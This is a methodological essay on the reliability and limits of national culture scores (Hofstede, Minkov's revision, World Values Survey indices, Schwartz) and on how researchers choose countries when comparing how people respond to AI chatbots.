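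### Whether the questions measure one thing

If four questions measure the same trait, high scores on one should go with high scores on the others. Psychologists usually check this with Cronbach's alpha. When the answers to each question are put on a common scale, the formula is:

α = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Here k is the number of questions and r is the average correlation between pairs of them, after reverse-scoring any that measure the dimension in the opposite direction. Researchers usually want an alpha of at least 0.70, which for four questions requires an average correlation of about 0.37. Alpha is zero if the questions are unrelated and negative if their average correlation is negative.

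The correlations can be calculated across people or across countries, and the two can give very different results. If three countries have average answers of 2, 3 and 4 on one question, and the same averages on another, the questions correlate perfectly across countries. But within each country, people's answers to the two questions might be unrelated. The questions could then be combined into a consistent country score, but they wouldn't work as a personality test. Komisarof and Akaliyski describe a real example in which 14 questions formed two dimensions across nations but four across individual Americans, and none of the four matched either national dimension.

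This is the main answer that Hofstede's defenders give to low alphas, and they are right that a low alpha across individuals doesn't discredit a country score. But the country averages still have to be consistent with one another, and researchers can test that.

Spector, Cooper and colleagues (2001), in *An International Study of the Psychometric Properties of the Hofstede Values Survey*, tested the 1994 questionnaire in samples from 23 nations or provinces. Most of the alphas for internal consistency across individuals fell below 0.60, a lenient standard. They also analysed each sample's average answers, as Hofstede's defenders would want, and found poor alphas for every dimension except long-term orientation. Their factor analysis of the averages did not recover Hofstede's five dimensions either.

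Hofstede objected that individual-level results were irrelevant, that the samples were poorly matched, and that the questionnaire must be reliable because so much evidence supported its validity. Spector and Cooper (2002), in *The Pitfalls of Poor Psychometric Properties*, replied that they had also reported country-level results, which were much the same as the individual-level ones. Gerlach and Eriksson report that Spector and Cooper also adjusted for the make-up of the samples, and that this did not improve the results. The appeal to validity is weak because most of the evidence concerned the IBM scores, and that evidence does not show that a revised set of questions is valid. But an alpha calculated from 23 averages is imprecise, so this study could not establish on its own whether the questionnaire is reliable.

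Gerlach and Eriksson used survey data from 22,863 people in 57 countries, 79% of them students, who answered the 2013 questions on three dimensions in 2019 and 2020. To address the objection about matching, Gerlach and Eriksson repeated the analysis with only the 8,620 female students aged 18 to 28. They also compared the new country scores with Hofstede's published scores, and with scores that Taras and colleagues had compiled from studies done between 2000 and 2010.

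| Dimension | Alpha across countries, everyone | Alpha across countries, young female students | Correlation with published scores | Correlation with scores compiled by Taras and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individualism | 0.04 | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.41 |
| Power distance | −0.71 | −0.34 | 0.17 | 0.14 |
| Indulgence | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.28 | No scores compiled |

The alpha of −0.71 for power distance implies an average correlation of about −0.12 between the questions. In the worked example in the previous section, all four answers raised Country A's score, but across these 57 real countries the answers tended slightly to cancel each other out.

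One obvious possible explanation is that the respondents were students. All eight questions on individualism and power distance concern work, and many of the students had probably never had a full-time job. But the same students also chose which qualities children should learn, and the national averages of their answers correlated at 0.65 with those from the World Values Survey across 46 countries. Student samples could evidently reveal national differences when the questions were good enough.

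The wording of the questions is a better explanation. Only one of the four power distance questions, the one about having two bosses, resembles a question in the IBM survey. It correlated at 0.54 with the published scores, while the other three correlated at between −0.11 and 0.14. These results are therefore strong evidence against the 2013 questionnaire, but much weaker evidence about whether the IBM scores were accurate around 1970. Hofstede reported good alphas for the IBM scores, 0.84 for power distance and 0.77 for individualism, but he had selected the questions after seeing the answers, which tends to make a scale look more consistent than it is.

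This affects any study that gives the 2013 questionnaire to a language model and compares the result with the published scores, as Luther and Brown did, and later Asseri and Asseri. A model that perfectly reproduced the answers of Gerlach and Eriksson's students would also match the published scores poorly, at least on these three dimensions, so a poor match can't show that a model misrepresents a country.

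### What Minkov kept and what he dropped

Michael Minkov, who had worked with Hofstede on two of the six dimensions, eventually rejected most of the model. In *A revision of Hofstede's model of national culture*, Minkov (2017) observed that nobody had fully replicated the model, and tested it on nearly 53,000 people in 56 countries. The data came from a 2015 survey run by Hofstede Insights, a consultancy that sold training based on the model, and paid for by the media company MediaCom. Unlike the IBM survey, the 2015 survey used probability samples that resembled each country's population on basic demographic traits. Minkov and Hofstede began revising the model together, then disagreed about how much to change.

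| Hofstede's dimension | What Minkov concluded | Place in the revised model |
|---|---|---|
| Individualism | Real, but in need of new questions | Kept and redefined |
| Power distance | Statistically inseparable from individualism | Merged into individualism |
| Masculinity | Inconsistent and not replicable | Dropped |
| Uncertainty avoidance | Inconsistent and not replicable | Dropped |
| Long-term orientation | Real, but in need of redefinition | Renamed monumentalism–flexibility |
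| Indulgence | Not formally rejected | Left out |

Monumentalism–flexibility contrasts societies that prize pride, consistency and fixed values with those that prize adaptability and self-improvement. In 2021, Minkov and Anneli Kaasa added to the case against masculinity and uncertainty avoidance when they tried and failed to replicate both across 47 countries using Hofstede's own approach. The two tests share an author, but it would still be unwise to choose countries by masculinity or uncertainty avoidance.

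Merging power distance with individualism is more debatable. Hofstede had acknowledged by 1991 that the two scores are closely correlated, and he separated them because they are different ideas. That is reasonable in theory, but a researcher who chooses some countries for high power distance and others for low individualism is largely using the same criterion for both. For the same reason, Fukui's correlation between power distance and the behaviour of AI agents in 16 languages, even if it were firmly established, might have as much to do with individualism.

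Minkov measures individualism with quite different questions from the IBM survey's. The IBM score compared how much people wanted personal time, freedom and challenge at work with how much they wanted training, good physical conditions and a chance to use their skills. None of the IBM questions mentions loyalty to a group. Minkov defines collectivism by pressure to conform, the pursuit of power and status, and the exclusion of outsiders. The topics of his seven new questions include religious observance, fame, avoiding conflict and being the boss.

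Some of these measures are strange too. People who arrive exactly on time count as individualists and those who are often late as collectivists, on the theory that lateness shows less concern for outsiders. Minkov and his co-authors admitted that their measures of inclusion and exclusion were "not strongly convincing". Wanting fame and power could just as easily be a sign of individualism.

The scores also combine two methods. The seven questions supplied scores for 55 countries, and in 2022 Minkov and Kaasa added 47 more using three World Values Survey questions on whether homosexuality, abortion and divorce are justifiable. The two methods don't give exactly the same results. The Netherlands is the most individualistic country by the seven questions, but Sweden would be by the other three.

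The old and new scores correlate at 0.75 across 58 countries, so they share about 56% of their variance. The new scores correlate more strongly than the old ones with political freedom and the rule of law, and at 0.70 or more with national income, gender equality and low corruption. Komisarof and Akaliyski count this in the new scores' favour, though Akaliyski has worked closely with Minkov on the revision. But these correlations follow partly from how the new scores were made. In *A revision of Hofstede's individualism-collectivism dimension*, Minkov, Dutt and colleagues (2017) based their definition of individualism on the main cultural differences between rich and developing countries. Such a score is bound to track wealth, so countries chosen for a large gap in individualism will usually differ greatly in income as well.

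### Two sets of scores under one name

According to its *Frequently asked questions*, The Culture Factor (formerly Hofstede Insights) replaced its scores for individualism and long-term orientation with ones from Minkov's research on 16 October 2023. The Hofstede family's own website kept the original scores. The table compares the old and new individualism scores for four countries. Those for the United States and Japan are as Komisarof and Akaliyski report them, and those for Australia and Austria are from The Culture Factor's *Country Comparison tool*.

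| Country | Old score | New score | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 91 | 60 | −31 |
| Japan | 46 | 62 | +16 |
| Australia | 90 | 73 | −17 |
| Austria | 55 | 77 | +22 |

The United States used to score 45 points above Japan on individualism and now scores two points below it. A study that chose these two countries to contrast individualism with collectivism no longer has that contrast under the new scores. The revision moved East Asian countries in general towards the middle of the scale or past it. Clearly Cultural, a website that reproduces the old scores, lists China at 20 and Germany at 67, so a paper that quotes those figures is using the old scores.

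The Culture Factor suggests that the American score fell because inequality has grown, and because IBM's American sample was mostly white while the new one reflected the census. Both may have contributed, but the questions also changed, so we can't tell from the 31-point drop how much Americans changed.

*Launching new Hofstede culture comparison tool*, on the Hofstede family's website, objects that the new score measures a different concept and shouldn't have the old name. This is fair, because the questions overlap so little. It also argues that few observers would call Japan more individualistic than the United States. This is less persuasive, because several other measures, including Schwartz's and GLOBE's, put the two countries close together. Even on Hofstede's old list, Japan ranked around 36th of 76, slightly on the individualist side of the middle.

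A 2002 meta-analysis by Daphna Oyserman and colleagues had already raised doubts about this contrast. It combined many studies statistically to compare people's answers to questionnaires on individualism and collectivism. White Americans were not less collectivist than Japanese or Koreans. They differed most clearly from Chinese respondents, who were both less individualistic and more collectivist. The result also depended on the questionnaire, and Gerlach and Eriksson quote the team's complaint that researchers define the concept in "overly broad and diffuse ways".

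In their joint paper, Komisarof and Akaliyski disagree with each other about how collectivist Japan is, because they differ on which groups count. Japan is fairly individualistic if collectivism means loyalty to extended family, religion or ethnic group, since the extended family matters less there than it used to. It looks much more collectivist if loyalty to employers and university clubs also counts. So researchers could reasonably place Japan differently when testing whether a chatbot defers to parents than when testing whether it defers to managers.

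The newest test, *Individualism–collectivism* (Akaliyski, Vignoles and colleagues, December 2025), built another index covering 102 countries and territories with about 88% of the world's population. It uses the World Values Survey and European Values Study to measure personal freedom, tolerance of people who are different, and equality between groups. *New Global Study debunks East vs West Cultural Stereotypes* (Harris, 2025) reports that Japan and the United States are only 2.2 points apart on the index's 100-point scale. Sweden scores highest, at 75.7, and Bangladesh, Egypt and Myanmar are the most collectivist. The similarity between Japan and the United States therefore doesn't depend on odd questions about punctuality.

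The team estimates that Hofstede's list places the English-speaking West 27 points too high on individualism and East Asia 22 points too low, figures that Harris also reports. They call for more caution because the team treats the new index as correct, and some of the gap could be real change since 1970. Minkov is one of the authors, so this is not an independent assessment of his revision.

Citing "Hofstede's scores" is no longer enough to show which numbers a study used to choose its countries. Even the date someone consulted The Culture Factor's website may mislead, because the site accidentally displayed an older set of scores during the first week of March 2025. Its current country profiles also mix new individualism scores with power distance scores from the original model, although Minkov no longer treats power distance as a separate dimension. The safest course is to publish the scores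 with the study and check whether using the other set would change the choice of countries.

### Whether the scores are out of date

Hofstede argued that national values have roots going back centuries, and that he had kept only questions whose results were stable across two IBM surveys. Those surveys were only a few years apart, so they are weak evidence of stability over the fifty years since. His stronger argument is that countries may change in parallel. If every country became ten points more individualistic, the old scores would be ten points too low, but the gaps between them would still be accurate, which is all a researcher needs to choose contrasting countries.

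Sjoerd Beugelsdijk, Robbert Maseland and André van Hoorn tested this in 2015 by reconstructing Hofstede's dimensions from the World Values Survey for an older and a younger generation. The younger generation was more individualistic and indulgent and less accepting of unequal power, but countries' relative positions had changed little. This is good evidence for the parallel-change argument, although it is based on reconstructed dimensions rather than the IBM questions.

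A 2012 meta-analysis by Taras and colleagues found that replications matched Hofstede's original country scores fairly closely, but that the match had weakened over time. Gerlach and Eriksson add that even the close match may be overstated, since researchers whose scores differed greatly from Hofstede's may have struggled to publish them. Komisarof and Akaliyski cite 2024 work by Jackson and Medvedev as a sign that national values may be moving apart. The scores' age is a good reason not to read them as descriptions of people today, but it is probably not the main reason to distrust them as a ranking, given how far a country can move when researchers change the questions or the sample.

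### What the dimensions predict

Hofstede's own standard was that the dimensions are worth keeping if they predict something. The largest test is a 2010 meta-analysis by Vas Taras, Bradley Kirkman and Piers Steel, which pooled 598 studies with more than 200,000 participants. All four original dimensions predicted outcomes at work, such as attitudes and behaviour, about equally well. The average correlation was 0.18, so a dimension explained about 3% of the variance in an outcome.

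That is small but not negligible. Cultural values predicted job performance and staff turnover less well than personality or demographic traits did, but predicted commitment to an organisation and attitudes to teamwork better. These results are in some tension with the failed replications of masculinity and uncertainty avoidance. One explanation is that the studies used many different questionnaires under Hofstede's labels, so scores published under a label can predict something even if answers to his own questions for it don't correlate well with each other.

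Taras, Kirkman and Steel also found stronger relationships when researchers measured their own participants' values than when they used existing scores. Researchers who recruit people in Japan and the United States for an AI study can do the same by adding a few questions on the relevant trait and checking whether the two groups differ.

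## What a national average can and cannot say about people

A country score could come from good questions and a large sample, and give the same result whenever researchers repeated the survey, yet still describe few of the people who live there, because it is an average. Schwartz's and GLOBE's scores and the coordinates on the Inglehart–Welzel map are also averages. How much this matters for an AI study depends on how much people within a country differ, and on whether respondents in different countries were in effect answering the same question.

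### How much people differ within a country

Researchers usually summarise how much countries differ, relative to the differences among people within them, as the share of variance that lies between countries. This share would be 100% if everyone within a country gave the same answer but countries differed, and 0% if every country had the same average. Taras, Steel and Kirkman (2016), in *Does Country Equate with Culture?*, pooled 558 studies that had used Hofstede's four original dimensions or close equivalents. Depending on the dimension, about 16 to 21% of the variance lay between countries and the rest within them.

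Taras and colleagues analysed the average scores of whole samples, such as a class of students or a group of managers. Averaging removes most of the differences between individuals, so the share of variation that lies between countries would probably be even lower if it were calculated from individual answers. But the study could also have underestimated this share. Taras and colleagues merged many smaller countries into regions, including all the Arab countries into one, which hides any differences among them. Some of the variation within countries may also reflect differences in how research teams chose their samples.

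Estimates from individual answers are lower. Hofstede calculated in 1980 that country accounted for 4.2% of the variance in IBM employees' answers, and Gerhart and Fang estimated 1 to 7% in a 2005 re-analysis. These figures probably understate how much countries differ, because they are for single questions, where careless or confused answers count as differences between individuals.

The share of variation that lies between countries also depends heavily on the subject. Palikot, Haas and Kryś (2025), in *Progressing Discourse From "How Much a Human's Life is Cultural?"*, calculated it for 243 questions in the latest wave of the WVS, with 87,882 respondents in 59 countries. The average was 31% for questions about sexuality and 26% for religion, but only 9% for science and technology. Even for sexuality, people differed more within countries than between them.

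The importance of family hardly varied between countries. A researcher studying the Indonesian daughter whose parents oppose her job overseas should be cautious with this result, because almost everyone says that family is important, including people who disagree about whether a grown daughter may defy her parents. *Whence differences in value priorities?* (Fischer and Schwartz, 2011) is a better guide. Across three sets of surveys, it found more agreement than disagreement between countries about which values matter most. Only conformity values looked like good candidates for something that compatriots share. In Schwartz's scheme these include obedience and honouring one's parents, so deference to parents may be one of the better subjects for a comparison between countries.

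Differences between countries are also modest among people who rate the safety of AI outputs. In the datasets that Saakyan and colleagues analysed, a rater's cultural zone accounted on average for about 5% of the variance between raters. Age, gender and ethnicity together accounted for about as much.

#### What a gap between two averages means

If 20% of the variance is between countries and 80% is within them, a typical country's average is about half a within-country standard deviation from the middle of all the country averages. The standard deviation, the usual measure of how far people lie from an average, is the square root of the variance, so the ratio of the between-country standard deviation to the within-country one is √(0.20/0.80) = 0.5.

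If scores in two countries follow bell curves with the same spread, and the averages differ by d within-country standard deviations, a random person from the higher-scoring country has a Φ(d/√2) chance of outscoring a random person from the other. Φ(x) is the proportion of a standard bell curve that lies below x. For d = 0.5, the chance is Φ(0.354), or 64%, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

| Gap between averages, in within-country standard deviations | Chance that a random person from the higher country outscores one from the lower | People in the lower country who score above the higher country's average |
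|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 64% | 31% |
| 1.0 | 76% | 16% |
| 2.0 | 92% | 2% |

In a survey of 1,000 people in each country, a gap of 0.5 standard deviations would be about 11 times its standard error, so the survey would almost certainly detect it. The tiny p-value would be evidence only that the averages differ. A chatbot that treated every user in the higher-scoring country as more deferential than every user in the other would often be wrong.

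The bell curve may also be a poor description. *Endogenous Partitions*, a working paper based on WVS data from 81 countries, groups people by their own answers. It measures antagonism within a group by how far apart people's answers are. Dividing a society into two or three such groups reduced this antagonism about ten times as much as dividing it by traits such as gender. The comparison favours the method, which chooses the groups to make that reduction as large as possible. Still, the American groups differed mainly over religion and morality. If they are far apart, the American average on those subjects may describe few people in either group.

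### When a pattern across countries reverses within them

The *ecological fallacy* is the mistake of inferring something about individuals from a relationship that holds only between group averages. Each cell in the invented data below shows one person's deference to parents, followed by their willingness to follow a chatbot's advice, both on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Country | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | Average |
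|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 3 | 2, 2 | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |
| B | 3, 5 | 4, 4 | 5, 3 | 4, 4 |
| C | 5, 7 | 6, 6 | 7, 5 | 6, 6 |

The two averages rise together, so the correlation across countries is +1. Within each country it is −1, because the most deferential person is always the least willing to follow the chatbot. The most deferential people might prefer to ask their parents, while people in Country C might follow chatbots more readily because they have fewer other sources of advice. A company that saw only the averages would conclude that deferential users need the most protection from bad advice, and would protect the wrong people in all three countries. Pooling the nine people would mislead the company in the same way, since the correlation is then +0.6.

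In 1950, the sociologist W. S. Robinson found that American states with more foreign-born residents had lower illiteracy, with a correlation of about −0.53. Among individuals the correlation was about +0.12, so immigrants were slightly more likely to be illiterate. The state-level correlation was negative because immigrants tended to settle in states where the other residents were more likely to be literate.

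A pattern among individuals within a country also may not hold between countries. If an experiment in Chicago finds that deferential users are harder to persuade, it doesn't follow that users in deferential countries are harder to persuade than Americans.

Brendan McSweeney, a critic of Hofstede's IBM survey, argues in *Fashion Founded on a Flaw* (2013) that researchers on national culture often wrongly assume that a national score applies to each person, and even treat it as the only cause of what that person does. For example, a researcher might claim that an Indonesian user obeyed a chatbot because Indonesia scores high on power distance, without finding out what the user thinks of authority or whether the advice was good.

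#### Traits of countries and traits of people

Dimensions that describe countries may not exist among individuals. *Are individual-level and country-level value structures different?* (Fischer, Vauclair and colleagues) recounts that Hofstede found no dimensions among individuals to match his four among countries, and that Schwartz ended up with separate sets of values for the two levels. *Are There Universal Aspects in the Structure and Contents of Human Values?* (Schwartz, 1994) describes ten types of individual value, which depend on which aims conflict when one person pursues them. Schwartz's seven country-level values describe how societies deal with shared problems, such as getting people to cooperate. For example, his hierarchy score for countries combines the importance of authority with the importance of humility. A person who seeks authority may care little about humility, but a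 hierarchical society needs some people to command and others to accept a humble position.

Na, Grossmann and colleagues (2010), in *Cultural differences are not always reducible to individual differences*, found the same problem with behavioural tests. Their social measures distinguished groups that see the self as embedded in relationships from groups that see it as separate. But the measures hardly correlated among individuals, so someone who appeared independent on one was little more likely to appear independent on another. Their tests of thinking style gave a similar result.

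Schwartz's and Inglehart's systems share a dimension when researchers compare countries, but among 46,444 individuals, the highest correlation between Schwartz's contrast of conservation with openness to change and any combination of Inglehart's two axes was only 0.24. Part of this difference would occur even if both systems described people well, because random errors in individual answers cancel out in a national average and correlations between averages therefore tend to be higher.

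Language models may be more consistent than people in this respect. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) trained models to prefer one side of everyday dilemmas based on Hofstede's dimensions, such as the individualist option over the collectivist one. The models then preferred that side in questions about work and family too, which the training had left out. Individualism can therefore be a coherent trait in a model even if it isn't one in most people. A model that is individualist on every question may resemble the average of an individualist country but hardly anyone who lives there. Dierking and colleagues also point out that training can turn a slight majority among raters into a strong preference for the majority view, which would make a model more uniform than its raters.

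### Whether the questions measure the same thing everywhere

Comparing national averages assumes that a questionnaire measures the same trait in the same way in every country, a condition called *measurement invariance*. Psychologists usually test it with a simple model of how people answer each question:

answer = τ + λ × trait + error

Here λ is how strongly the answer depends on the trait, and τ is the answer expected from someone whose trait score is zero. The weakest of the three levels of invariance, *configural* invariance, requires only that the same questions belong together in each country. *Metric* invariance also requires each question's λ to be the same in every country, and it lets researchers compare how the trait relates to something else, such as trust in chatbots. To compare averages, they need *scalar* invariance, which also requires each question's τ to be the same.

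Suppose people in two countries are equally deferential, with an average trait score of 3, and λ is 1 in both. τ is 0 in one country and 0.5 in the other, perhaps because its translator chose a milder word for "obey". The average answers are then 3 and 3.5, and the whole difference comes from the translation. If answers have a standard deviation of one point within each country, this difference is as large as the half-deviation gap discussed above.

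Scalar invariance is hard to achieve across many countries. The European Social Survey's 21-question values scale reached metric invariance across 20 countries, but scalar invariance only within smaller sets of them. Researchers can therefore use the scale to test whether people who value tradition trust institutions more in all 20 countries, but not to rank all 20 by how traditional they are.

#### The dispute over World Values Survey indices

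The best-known dispute is about *emancipative values*, an index that the political scientist Christian Welzel built from WVS questions about autonomy, gender equality, sexual and reproductive choice, and having a say in public life. In 2018 Boris Sokolov argued that researchers shouldn't compare countries' scores because the questions don't relate to one another in the same way in every country, which is what invariance tests check. In 2021 Welzel and colleagues replied to such critics that failed invariance tests are often a product of arithmetic.

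Two yes/no questions illustrate their argument. In a permissive country, 98% of people might accept divorce and 60% abortion. Even if everyone who accepts abortion also accepts divorce, the correlation between the answers can't exceed about 0.17, because hardly anyone rejects divorce. In a country where half the people accept each, the correlation could be as high as 1. A standard test would then indicate that the questions work differently in the two countries, even though people in both may understand them the same way.

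Welzel and colleagues also treated the index as a sum of separate components. They thought it could add up different emancipative values without requiring them to go together in each person, just as a measure of living standards can add up income, schooling and life expectancy. On this view, the index should be judged by whether national scores relate as expected to other national characteristics, such as how democratic a country is.

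Bart Meuleman and colleagues disagreed with all of this in a reply in the same journal. They pointed out that statistical methods for answers with only a few options can allow for people crowding at one end of the scale. They argued that treating the index as a sum requires a theory of why these ingredients belong in it, and removes one way of checking them. They also denied that expected correlations can prove an index unbiased. For example, people in richer countries might give tolerant answers partly because they think the interviewer expects them. This bias would make the index correlate with national wealth, and the correlation would look like evidence of validity. Ronald Fischer, whose work with Schwartz appears above, wrote a commentary titled *Evidence of Validity Does Not Rule Out Systematic Bias*.

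Meuleman and colleagues have the better argument about validity, because a correlation with wealth can't distinguish the trait from a bias that also correlates with wealth. But Welzel and colleagues are right that a failed test doesn't show how large the bias is, or whether respondents misunderstood anything. A bias of half a standard deviation could account for the entire gap between two countries with similar scores, but only a quarter of a gap of two standard deviations. Researchers who choose countries by such an index could recalculate it with each question left out in turn, and avoid pairs whose order depends on a single question.

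### Comparing oneself with compatriots

Even if a questionnaire passes every invariance test, people may answer it by comparing themselves with those around them. A man who is 1.80 metres tall might describe himself as rather short in the Netherlands and tall in Indonesia. Steven Heine and colleagues (2002) called this the *reference-group effect* and argued that it distorts cross-cultural comparisons of how much people agree with statements about themselves.

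If everyone judged their own deference only by comparison with their compatriots, every country would average near the middle of the scale, however different the countries really were. Heine and colleagues thought this explained why standard questionnaires didn't show East Asians to be more collectivist than North Americans, even though experts on the two regions agreed that they were. When the researchers changed whom people compared themselves with, the expected differences became larger. People from different cultural backgrounds living in one country also differed more than people in different countries did, presumably because they judged themselves by more similar standards.

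The experiment with different comparison groups is good evidence that the reference-group effect exists. The agreement among experts is weaker evidence, because experts can share a stereotype. The effect could explain why Oyserman's meta-analysis did not find Japanese respondents more collectivist than white Americans. It is a less convincing explanation for the 2.2-point gap between Japan and the United States in the recent index, because that index draws partly on questions about other people's rights and behaviour. Fischer and Schwartz found agreement on values across countries and ruled out the effect as an explanation.

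Invariance tests can miss differences in the local standards people judge themselves by. If a high standard lowers people's answers to every question in proportion to how strongly each depends on the trait, the results look exactly like those from a country with less of the trait. Questions about facts work better because they invite less comparison with others. "Did you consult your parents before accepting your last job?" is much less likely to make people compare themselves with other people's children than "Do you follow your parents' advice?" The same problem affects AI studies. Someone who says they rely on a chatbot "a lot" in a city where few people have tried one may use it less than someone in Seoul who says "a little".

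GLOBE and the tightness-looseness survey ask people about their country instead of themselves, which creates a similar difficulty. Respondents need another country in mind to judge whether their own has strict norms, and many have never lived abroad.

### Whether culture belongs to nations

All of this assumes that a nation has a culture to measure. Critics call this assumption *essentialism*, or treating a group as if all its members shared a fixed inner nature. McSweeney says in *Collective cultural mind programming* that anthropology has abandoned the idea of a national culture as a unique, closed and enduring set of shared values, but that Hofstede, GLOBE and others have made it popular again in management research.

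The French researcher Philippe d'Iribarne, whose team has studied organisations in about 40 countries, made a related objection. He argued that most societies are divided into groups that are more or less hostile to one another, and that people create meanings as well as inherit them. He thought an assumption of uniformity might suit a close-knit community, but not a nation. Hofstede considered their work complementary, with his scores as the skeleton and d'Iribarne's case studies as the flesh. But adding detail to the scores doesn't answer d'Iribarne's objection to assuming that a nation is uniform.

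*Against 'softmaxing' culture* (Mwesigwa, 2025) makes a similar case in AI research. The softmax function turns a model's raw scores into probabilities and favours the most likely outputs. Mwesigwa uses it as a metaphor for how AI flattens culture into its most common expressions, and thinks researchers who test models should begin by asking "when is culture?" instead of "what is culture?". The paper draws on *Culture Is Not Trivia* (Zhou, Bamman and Bleaman, 2025), which Mwesigwa reads as arguing that broad definitions of culture limit what researchers can evaluate. Mwesigwa adds that fixing a culture in a dataset risks stereotyping the people it is supposed to represent.

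Mwesigwa follows the Ghanaian philosopher Kwasi Wiredu in arguing that people have much in common across cultures, and that without universals they couldn't communicate across them at all. The question is then how universals relate to particular situations. The paper provides no procedure for choosing samples, but this question suggests one. Researchers could have Indonesian and American users ask a chatbot for a spreadsheet formula, for advice about a quarrel with a manager, and for advice about taking a job against their parents' wishes. If the two groups respond differently only to the advice about parents, the researchers have learned when nationality matters, which an average over all three requests would have hidden.

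Hofstede defends using nations on the grounds that they are usually the only units with comparable data. Taras and colleagues object that researchers settled on countries without first checking whether another grouping would work better. Their example of an arbitrary border is Nigeria, which Britain created in 1914 by merging two neighbouring colonies for administrative convenience. But borders also change the people inside them. Palikot, Haas and Kryś mention North and South Korea, where people with a common history have grown different after decades under different governments.

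The alternatives to country that Taras and colleagues tested have less of an advantage than their results suggest. They report that occupation, economic freedom, corruption and several other characteristics grouped values better than country did, judging mainly by the F-statistic. This statistic compares differences between groups with differences within them, and it tends to favour a few broad groups over many narrow ones. For masculinity, occupation had a much higher F-statistic than country (18.3 against 6.2) but explained less of the variance (12.8% against 18.5%). Economic freedom and corruption are also national figures, so grouping people by them still means sorting whole countries. The result for occupation is more useful, because occupation explained more of the variance than country did for both power distance and individualism. A difference between Indonesian managers and American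 students may therefore have little to do with their countries.

There is also good evidence that national averages reflect real differences between nations. In *Is National Culture a Meaningful Concept?*, Minkov and Hofstede (2012) used WVS data from 299 regions in 28 countries to test whether regions resemble others in the same nation more than regions abroad. According to van Pinxteren, who re-examined their approach, 58 of the 64 African regions grouped with the rest of their nation, even though colonial powers drew many of the borders. This is compatible with 80% of the variance lying within countries, because two regions can have almost the same average while the people within each differ greatly. Administrative regions can also contain several ethnic groups, so similar regional averages may hide large differences between those groups.

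Different measures of the same trait also tend to give similar results for countries. The *Online Supplementary Materials* for *Individualism-Collectivism* compare five measures of individualism and related values across 37 countries, including Hofstede's, GLOBE's and Schwartz's. The correlations between them range from 0.70 to 0.92, which is too high for scores that are mostly noise.

Lack of data on other groups is a weaker excuse than it was in 1980. The WVS publishes individual answers along with each respondent's region, education and religion, so researchers can calculate averages for groups that cut across borders. Palikot, Haas and Kryś repeated their analysis for seven cultural zones, 791 regions and 3,524 towns and other residential areas, and the same topics varied most each time. Researchers who recruit their own participants for an AI study can record the same details, then check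 whether Indonesians and Americans with the same occupation and a similar degree of religious belief still respond differently to the chatbot.

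## Rules for choosing which countries to test

Researchers who compare countries have to pick a few out of about 200, and they seldom explain how. Saakyan and colleagues searched 1,062 candidate records for AI safety datasets that reported both the raters' demographic traits and their country, and found eight. Most of the eight had no theoretical basis for their mix of countries. One used the World Values Survey to plan its recruitment, and two applied Hofstede's dimensions only in side analyses.

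| Rule | What the researcher takes for granted | What a result can show |
|---|---|---|
| Convenience | Countries within easy reach are like the rest in every way that matters | Whether the finding holds in those countries |
| Two extremes on a score | The two countries differ in little else that matters | Whether the finding survives a large contrast |
| Even spread along one dimension | Nothing else that matters changes along with the score | Whether the effect grows, shrinks or bends |
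| One country per cultural zone or quadrant | One country can stand in for its group | Whether the finding holds across broad types of values |
| Most-similar pair | The pair match on everything except the suspected cause | Whether that cause might matter |
| Most-different pair | No two influences cancel each other out | Whether the finding survives many differences at once |
| Weighting by population or AI users | Every person, or every user, counts equally | The average effect on people or users |

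### What convenience leaves out

Researchers usually choose sites by convenience, even for expensive field experiments. *Stratified Sampling Using Cluster Analysis* (Tipton, 2014) cites a count of 273 social experiments, only seven of which used randomly chosen sites.

A long list of countries can still be a narrow sample. Many Labs 2 repeated 28 psychological studies with 15,305 people in 36 countries, but 39% of the participants were in the United States, and most of the rest were in other Western countries. They were recruited through universities and Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Only three of the 28 effects differed between WEIRD and less WEIRD countries. That comparison grouped Chile with Germany and Sweden, but not with Uruguay, and it classed the American University of Sharjah, in the United Arab Emirates, as not rich. *Methodological concerns underlying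 a lack of evidence for cultural heterogeneity* argues that convenience sampling isn't harmless, because researchers recruit through their own networks and readers then assume the sample is representative. Better measures of culture barely changed the Many Labs 2 results, but they could only be applied to the people the study had recruited.

Researchers who test outside the West often choose East Asia, where universities are well equipped to take part. *WEIRD-Confucian Comparisons* (Krys et al., 2025) analysed nearly 1.5 million scientific abstracts and, separately, 60 large cross-cultural projects covering 153 countries. East Asian societies with a Confucian heritage dominated the research on non-WEIRD cultures. Post-communist societies outside the European Union were under-represented, and the Pacific Islands, the Caribbean, Middle Africa and Central Asia were almost absent. Psychologists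 nevertheless tend to generalise from these East Asian samples to "non-WEIRD" people in general.

East Asia has about a fifth of the world's population and the West about 12%, so a study that represented both perfectly would still leave out two-thirds of humanity. A finding that holds in Boston and Seoul holds across different languages and family norms, but it hasn't been tested where income, schooling or internet access is much lower. Krys and colleagues want studies to cover at least seven countries, and ideally 50 or more. A team that can afford to test only in Japan can at least limit its conclusions to Japan rather than apply them to all non-WEIRD populations.

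### Extremes, spreads and pairs

A researcher who can afford to test only two countries might choose the highest and lowest scorers on a trait, because a large gap should make the trait's effect easiest to detect. Suppose the question is again whether young women follow a chatbot's advice to take a job overseas against their parents' wishes. If Americans and Indonesians respond alike, differences in individualism probably matter little, unless another influence cancels them out. If they respond differently, individualism may not be the reason, because the two countries also differ in income, religion, language and much else, and a single comparison can't separate these influences.

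Spacing four or more countries evenly along the scale shows the shape of the relationship. If 30% of women follow the advice in the countries at both ends and 50% do in the middle, a study of only the two end countries would find no difference. But each added country also differs in its history and institutions, which the score doesn't capture.

Choosing one country per cultural zone gives variety on several traits at once. But it can't show that the zones matter, because a result from Brazil alone might be due to something about Latin America or about Brazil in particular. With two countries in each zone, the researcher could check whether countries in the same zone resemble each other more than countries in different zones do.

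Political scientists often choose pairs of countries that are either similar or different. In a most-similar pair, the countries match as closely as possible except on the suspected cause. CREHate, one of the datasets that Saakyan and colleagues reviewed, applies part of this logic to five countries. Its Australian, British, American, Singaporean and South African raters judged posts in English, so translation can't explain their disagreements. But the countries may be too alike, since Britain and Singapore are among the closest to the United States in cultural distance.

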